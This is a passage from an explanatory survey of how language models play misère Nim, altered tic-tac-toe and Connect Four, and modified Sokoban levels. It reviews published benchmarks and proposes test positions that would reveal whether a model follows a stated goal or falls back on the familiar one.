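A model can therefore beat the perfect player only in the 50 games in which it moves second. The three top-tier models won all 50, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5. Of the other three, GPT-5 mini won 49, GPT-OSS 120B won 47 and GPT-5 nano won 44. GPT-5 nano also had the lowest share of optimal moves, at 95.5%. The 50 games in which a model moved first did not count toward this measure, because every move from a lost position is optimal.

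These results are better evidence of the models' goal than the tic-tac-toe results are. Normal and misère Nim have different winning moves only when exactly one pile has more than one stone. A player's move from such a position can therefore show which rule it is following, and a player who keeps a winning position has to move from exactly one such position in every game.

Suppose the opponent begins by removing the pile of seven, which leaves {1, 3, 5}. The only winning reply under either rule is to reduce the pile of five to two. If the opponent then removes the pile of three, {1, 2} remains.

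| Move from {1, 2} | Normal rule: taking the last stone wins | Misère rule: taking the last stone loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pile of two, leaving {1} | Loses | Wins |
| Cut the pile of two to one, leaving {1, 1} | Wins | Loses |
| Remove the pile of one, leaving {2} | Loses | Loses |

A model that played perfectly for the normal goal would make the right moves until the normal and misère strategies differed, and then lose. It would have lost all 50 games to the perfect player but still had a move score of about two-thirds, since each game had about three scored moves and only the last would be wrong. The tested models won between 44 and 50 games, so they almost always chose the misère move at that point.

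This shows that language models can play a whole game correctly under a reversed rule, but not that they can set aside a familiar goal, because misère Nim is familiar too. The characters in the 1961 film *Last Year at Marienbad* play it with the same four piles. A model could have learned the misère strategy from descriptions of Nim, without working out how the reversal changes play. The change is also small, since it affects one choice near the end, whereas misère tic-tac-toe requires a different approach from the opening.

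Rada and Lisý did not test normal Nim. Playing both normal and misère Nim from the same piles would be more informative. A model that follows the stated rule should win as the second player in both, while one that uses only the misère strategy would lose every game of normal Nim against a perfect player.

The disguised versions don't fill this gap, because they all keep the misère rule. In "Inverse Nim", players add stones until each pile reaches a target size, instead of removing them, but whoever completes the last target still loses. Most models played almost as well as they had without the disguise. GPT-OSS 120B had the largest fall, from 98.0% to 91.7% in Inverse Nim. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in that version, although it named Nim in only 76% of its reasoning summaries.

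### Altered tic-tac-toe and Connect Four in whole games

No published study appears to use an exact solver to score language models' moves in whole games of misère tic-tac-toe, or of tic-tac-toe or Connect Four with a different board size or line length. Existing studies of whole games mostly use the standard rules, rate models by their results against each other, or lack an exact solution.

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an open collection of text-based games in which models can play against each other and against people. It lists tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, which is played on nested boards, but not misère tic-tac-toe or a separate Connect Four game with a different line length.

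The collection later grew to more than 100 games, according to the description of *textarena 0.7.4* (Guertler, 2025). The description does not list them all, so a reversed version could have been added later. It also announces MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference that used TextArena games requiring theory of mind (reasoning about what other players know and want), whereas tic-tac-toe and Connect Four hide nothing from either player.

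A misère game in TextArena would not be enough to reveal a model's goal. Guertler and colleagues rate models with TrueSkill, which updates each player's estimated skill after every match. If two models both tried to complete a line in misère tic-tac-toe, the first to succeed would lose, and the other's rating would rise even though it had pursued the same wrong goal.

Mistakes can be hard to see from the results of games between models under the standard rules too. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a tic-tac-toe game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash missed an immediate win and GPT-4o won on the next move. Topsakal and colleagues recorded no draws in 210 tic-tac-toe games in which the models saw the board as a picture. Since perfect play leads to a draw, each game must have included a losing mistake or a disqualification.

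Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained language models on moves chosen by game-playing programs and included games with systematically changed rules in their evaluation. Training raised the win rate of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 15% to 45% on games it had not trained on. The programs chose moves with learned networks and a search of 50 simulations, not an exact solver, so their moves may be strong without being optimal.

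In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, a language model writes a program that implements the rules of a larger tic-tac-toe, and the tests check that program rather than the model's own play.

PlyBench could be extended to misère tic-tac-toe, but its scoring would need some changes. Rada and Lisý leave out the first move because every opening draws in the standard game, but in the misère game only the centre does. A model that opens anywhere else will lose to a perfect player, so none of its later moves would count. Opening in the centre would be weak evidence of the model's goal, since the centre is also usually recommended in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Starting each game from a drawn position a few moves in would avoid both problems, and a tester could choose starting positions that soon lead to diagnostic ones.

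Misère Connect Four on the usual board has a similar problem. The second player can always win by copying, so a model that moves first against this strategy can never make a scored mistake. Only games in which the model moves second would provide evidence.

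## Solving Sokoban when the layout changes

A tester can move one wall or goal at a time in a Sokoban level and see whether a model makes a new plan or repeats a solution that no longer works.

### One level, changed in three ways

The small level used earlier to explain exact search has a shortest solution of six moves: up, left, down, left, down, right. Here it is again, with three altered versions.

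```
Original    A           B           C
######      ######      ######      ######
#....#      #....#      #....#      #.#..#
#.BP.#      #.BP.#      #.BPG#      #.BP.#
#..G.#      #...G#      #....#      #..G.#
######      ######      ######      ######
```

In level A the goal is one square further right. In level B it is at the right end of the middle row, and level C has a new wall above the box. The table shows what happens if a player uses one level's shortest solution in another level.

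| Solution taken from | Level played | Shortest solution there | Result of repeating the old moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 7 moves | Unsolved, one push short |
| Original | B | 6 moves | Deadlock on the third move |
| Original | C | 12 moves | Deadlock on the fourth move |
| C | Original | 6 moves | Solved in 12 moves |

In level B, the third of the old moves pushes the box against the bottom wall. From there the box can only slide sideways, so it can't reach the goal, which is no longer in that row. The player should instead go round to the left of the box and push it right twice: up, left, left, down, right, right.

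In level C, the new wall blocks the second move. The third move takes the player back to the starting square, and the fourth pushes the box against the left-hand wall, where it is stuck. The shortest solution is now down, left, left, up, right, down, right, right, up, up, left, down. These twelve moves also solve the original level, which needs only six.

When replaying an answer, the tester should stop once the box reaches the goal. If the box never gets there, a search from the final position shows whether the level is still solvable. The tester can then report four results separately: a shortest solution, a longer solution, a failure that leaves the level solvable, and a deadlock.

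To tell whether the model repeated the old solution, the tester has to compare its answer with the old moves, because repetition can lead to a longer solution, a repairable failure or a deadlock. In level B, the first two old moves also begin a shortest new solution, so only the third, a push, is evidence of repetition. That push may also be ordinary bad planning, so the tester should give level B to a model that has not seen the original and check how often it makes the same push.

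Level B gives the fairest of the three comparisons because its shortest solution has the same number of moves and pushes as the original's. A model that fails on level C may be unable to plan twelve moves.

### Longer corridors

In January 2026, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, tested the effect of length with almost nothing else to plan. Each of their levels is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box between them. A corridor of five squares might look like this:

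```
#######
#P.B.G#
#######
```

The solution is to move right three times. The model only has to work out how many moves to make. The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares in steps of five, and each length appeared in four orientations, which made 80 levels. After seeing one solved example, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B attempted every level eight times.

All three models did best on short corridors. Their success fell sharply once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and they failed almost completely on the longest corridors. GPT-5-mini had an odd peak at 50 squares, which the researchers suspect came from memorised text. The models reasoned at greater length on longer corridors, often repeating the same step until they reached the output limit.

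Monti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to miscounting. If a model makes a counting mistake with probability p at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of length ℓ without one is

$$(1-p)^{\ell}$$

This formula predicts a gentler decline than the one observed. A model that solved 60% of corridors with 25 squares should solve 36% of those with 50 and 13% of those with 100. Near-total failure on long corridors suggests that mistakes also become more frequent as the corridor grows.

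The scoring understates how well the models solved the levels. *SokoBench* accepts only an answer with exactly the right number of moves. But the goal is next to the end wall, so an answer with too many moves would still push the box onto it. A model that always gave 200 moves in the right direction would score zero despite solving every level.

The researchers also found answers that would put the player on the goal square itself, and took them as evidence that the model had ignored the box and walls. However, they also ignored obstacles when calculating the player's final position. An answer one move too long would produce the same result.

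In a second experiment, the model could pass the level to a planning program. The researchers supplied the rules of Sokoban in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and the model had to describe the starting position. The program then searched for the solution, so the model didn't have to plan the moves. Only GPT-5-mini used the tools reliably enough for the full test.

With the planner, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell more gradually as the corridors grew, but the overall improvement was modest. Only seven of the 320 runs produced syntax errors. In many of the other failures, the planner correctly solved a corridor that was too short, because the model had miscounted the squares when describing it. This experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lies in reading the board, although *SokoBench* presents its results as a limit on planning ahead.

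GPT-5-mini also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones. Rotating a corridor doesn't change the number of moves, but it changes the text, because a vertical corridor takes a new line for every square. Layouts that are equally hard for a solver may not be equally hard for a language model.

Monti and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary Sokoban levels in which a planner helped more. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% to 12% of the levels alone and about 43% with one. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the limit of 25 to 30 moves may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

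Other researchers have also improved results by making the board easier to read. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small models on Sokoban with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 25.6% of levels after ordinary training, and 52.7% when the prompt also listed the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals. It solved 59.8% when the researchers first trained it to describe each board and predict the next one.

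Coordinates alone did not help every model. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 31.4% to 26.2% with them, but rose to 49.7% when the model was also trained to predict boards. The goal was the same throughout, so a model can fail at Sokoban for reasons unrelated to which goal it pursues.

### Larger grids, extra boxes and new symbols

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 6 by 6 levels with one box. It then tested the model on levels drawn with different symbols and, separately, on 8 by 8 levels with two boxes.

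The table shows the success rates of two versions. The first, which could make up to six moves per turn, did best on the original kind of level. The second comes from a separate comparison of training with and without written reasoning.

| Version | Original kind of level | New symbols | 8 × 8 grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to six moves per turn | 33.6% | 31.6% | 6.6% |
| Trained with written reasoning | 21.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
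| Trained without written reasoning | 20.7% | 26.2% | 2.7% |

Each test used 256 levels, so the margin of error for the higher rates is 5 or 6 percentage points. New symbols made no clear difference to the first two versions, but all three solved almost none of the larger levels. Written reasoning didn't help with either change.

In the standard setting, Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt after ten moves, which may have made the larger levels harder for a reason unrelated to transfer. One extra wall in level C raised the shortest solution from six to twelve moves, and any larger level that needed more than ten would have counted as a failure however well the model planned. The larger levels also have both a bigger grid and a second box, so the results don't show which change caused more trouble.

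*Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (ROLL team, June 2025) used the same three kinds of level to demonstrate a training library. The team's model, also Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, improved its success rate from 13.3% to 35.2% on new 6 by 6 levels with one box. The team also set up the larger levels and the levels with new symbols, but gave no success rates for them.

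The team also trained the model on Frozen Lake alone, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. This raised its success rate in simple Sokoban to as much as 23.8%, a gain nearly half as large as the one from training on Sokoban itself. Frozen Lake has no boxes, so some of the improvement probably came from general skills such as reading a grid and giving valid moves. During the Sokoban training, the share of moves that had an effect rose from 43.6% to 73.4%. A higher success rate after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at planning pushes.

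In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues separated the two changes that *RAGEN* had combined. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on 6 by 6 levels with one box. The basic form of supervised fine-tuning used 3,981 positions, each with a correct next move found by breadth-first search. They then tested the models on levels with a larger grid, a second box, or both, and on levels where the four moves were renamed.

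The table gives Qwen's success rates, with a limit of 30 moves. In the column for renamed moves, the model was told in the prompt to answer with the numbers 1 to 4 instead of up, down, left and right.

| Training | Original kind of level | Renamed moves | 10 × 10 grid | Two boxes | 10 × 10 grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moves only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Correct moves, varied names | 91% | 89% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
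| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Worked reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

After basic fine-tuning, adding a second box reduced Qwen's success more than enlarging the grid did. Llama showed the same pattern, with its success rate falling from 92% to 53% on the larger grid, 30% with two boxes and 8% with both changes. A second box adds new kinds of deadlock, while a larger grid with one box mainly requires longer walks and more pushes.

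### The dispute over memorisation

Renaming the moves left the levels as easy as before, yet both models' scores dropped to zero after basic fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues had reported similar failures earlier in 2025 and concluded that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Lin and colleagues reproduced the failures but attributed them to the training data, in which the names of the moves never changed, so the models could learn the task without using the sentence that defined them.

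To test this explanation, the researchers told the models to answer with numbers but accepted only the old names for the moves, such as "up" and "left". A model that followed the prompt would always fail, but Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%. The models could still solve the levels, but they kept using the old names.

This test resembles the one for standard-rule errors. It concerns the names of the moves, however, and not the purpose of the game.

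The researchers then replaced the four names with random words in every training example, so that the model had to use the definitions. Qwen's success rate with numbered moves rose from 0% to 89% and Llama's from 0% to 91%, while both fell to zero under the old names. This is strong evidence that prompts that never varied caused the original failure. But training with varied names didn't improve results on harder levels. Qwen got slightly worse on the larger grid, and Llama's success rate with two boxes fell from 30% to 18%.

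Worked reasoning helped most on levels with an extra box, raising Qwen's success from 35% to 57% and Llama's from 30% to 58%. On the hardest levels, which were larger and had two boxes, both models did best when the training data combined worked reasoning with varied names, but Qwen still solved only 40% and Llama 30%.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. Llama reached only 43% on the original kind of level when trained with reinforcement learning, so its poor results on changed levels may reflect weak training more than weak transfer. The reward also depended on matching the search program's move. In level B, the player can go round the box by the top or the bottom in the same number of moves, but only the route the search program chose earns this kind of reward.

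Reinforcement learning also contributed to the fine-tuned models' success. The worked reasoning came from a third model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained this way on the same task. They also picked the stage of each training run with the highest average score on the tests themselves, which tends to make the reported rates too high.

Fine-tuning evidently can make a model depend on the wording of its training prompts. But Qwen solved 64% of the larger one-box levels after training only on correct moves from small ones, so it had learned more than a set of memorized solutions. *RAGEN* also gives a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning is better. Its small model solved 74.6% of levels of the original kind after fine-tuning and 20.3% after reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues reported no fine-tuning results for changed levels.

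### Reaching a goal without pushing boxes

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) looked more directly at whether a model pursues its goal. The open model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid with walls to a goal square. The researchers used A* search to find the shortest paths and counted a step as correct if it lay on any of them.

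On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of steps were correct, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. The share of correct steps was 100% on grids without inner walls and 66.6% in complete mazes. Accuracy per move would be a less useful measure in Sokoban, because a wrong push may be impossible to undo, unlike a wrong step in a maze.

The researchers also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the starting square with the goal. These changes preserve the length of the shortest path, and none made a statistically significant difference. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, had trouble with vertical corridors in *SokoBench*. The format of the grids may explain some of this, because Arghal and colleagues made each square exactly one token, which should make squares easier to count.

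Of these experiments, one involving a key comes closest to testing competing goals. In one version of the grid, the model had to collect the key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key.

In a third version, one of two equally short paths to the goal passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, though choosing that path was not a mistake. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs on matching grids without one, but with about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be chance.

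The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always set that association aside. This would resemble completing three in a row when doing so loses the game, although the model nearly always went on to the goal when the key was useless and there was no door. The researchers did not compare the key with another conspicuous object, which would have shown whether the key's usual meaning mattered.

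They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The better type of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the player and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong steps would have been correct on the reconstructed grid. The researchers conclude that many errors came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

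Some of those matches are probably coincidences, because two of the four directions are often equally good. The model's steps fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one at every grid size, so the reconstruction is only a rough guide to what the model used. The model's moves did not change when the researchers altered the activations in a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the information the probes found guided the model's steps.

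### Changing the goal of Sokoban

All the Sokoban experiments above kept the usual goal, so the models' failures are evidence about reading, planning and transfer. *RAGEN* includes a task with swapped rewards, but the model chooses between two gambles there, and the goal is still to earn as much as possible.

To change the goal, it is better to give the box a different destination than to ask the player to keep every box off the goal squares, which requires no moves in most levels. In the next level, G is the usual goal symbol and X marks a second square.

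```
######
#.P..#
#.B.X#
#..G.#
######
```

The tester gives the model this board twice, first with the usual goal of pushing the box onto G, then with the goal of pushing it onto X. The table lists the fewest moves needed for each goal, including the move in the first column.

| First move | Box must reach G | Box must reach X |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 4 | Impossible |
| Left | 6 | 4 |
| Right | 6 | 6 |

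The only shortest solution begins with down if the target is G and with left if it is X. The position is therefore diagnostic, much like the tic-tac-toe boards, except that the best move here is the one that starts a shortest solution. Either target takes four moves and two pushes, so the new target does not require a longer plan. If the model is told to use X but pushes the box down, it makes the right move for the usual target and loses the level.

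As in tic-tac-toe, the tester needs many positions and a comparison with random play, which would move down here a third of the time. Swapping G and X in half of the levels would guard against a model that prefers to push boxes down. Asking the model for the coordinates of the target and the box would help identify reading errors. A version with two unfamiliar symbols would show how much the model's choice depends on the usual goal symbol, a comparison missing from the experiment with the key.

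The test could also include trained models. Lin and colleagues found that models learned to ignore an instruction that never changed during training, and models could learn to ignore a sentence stating the goal in the same way. A tester could train one model only on levels with the usual goal and another on levels where the target varies, then give both a target symbol that neither has seen. Scoring every answer against both the stated target and the usual one would show whether a model that failed had solved the familiar puzzle instead.
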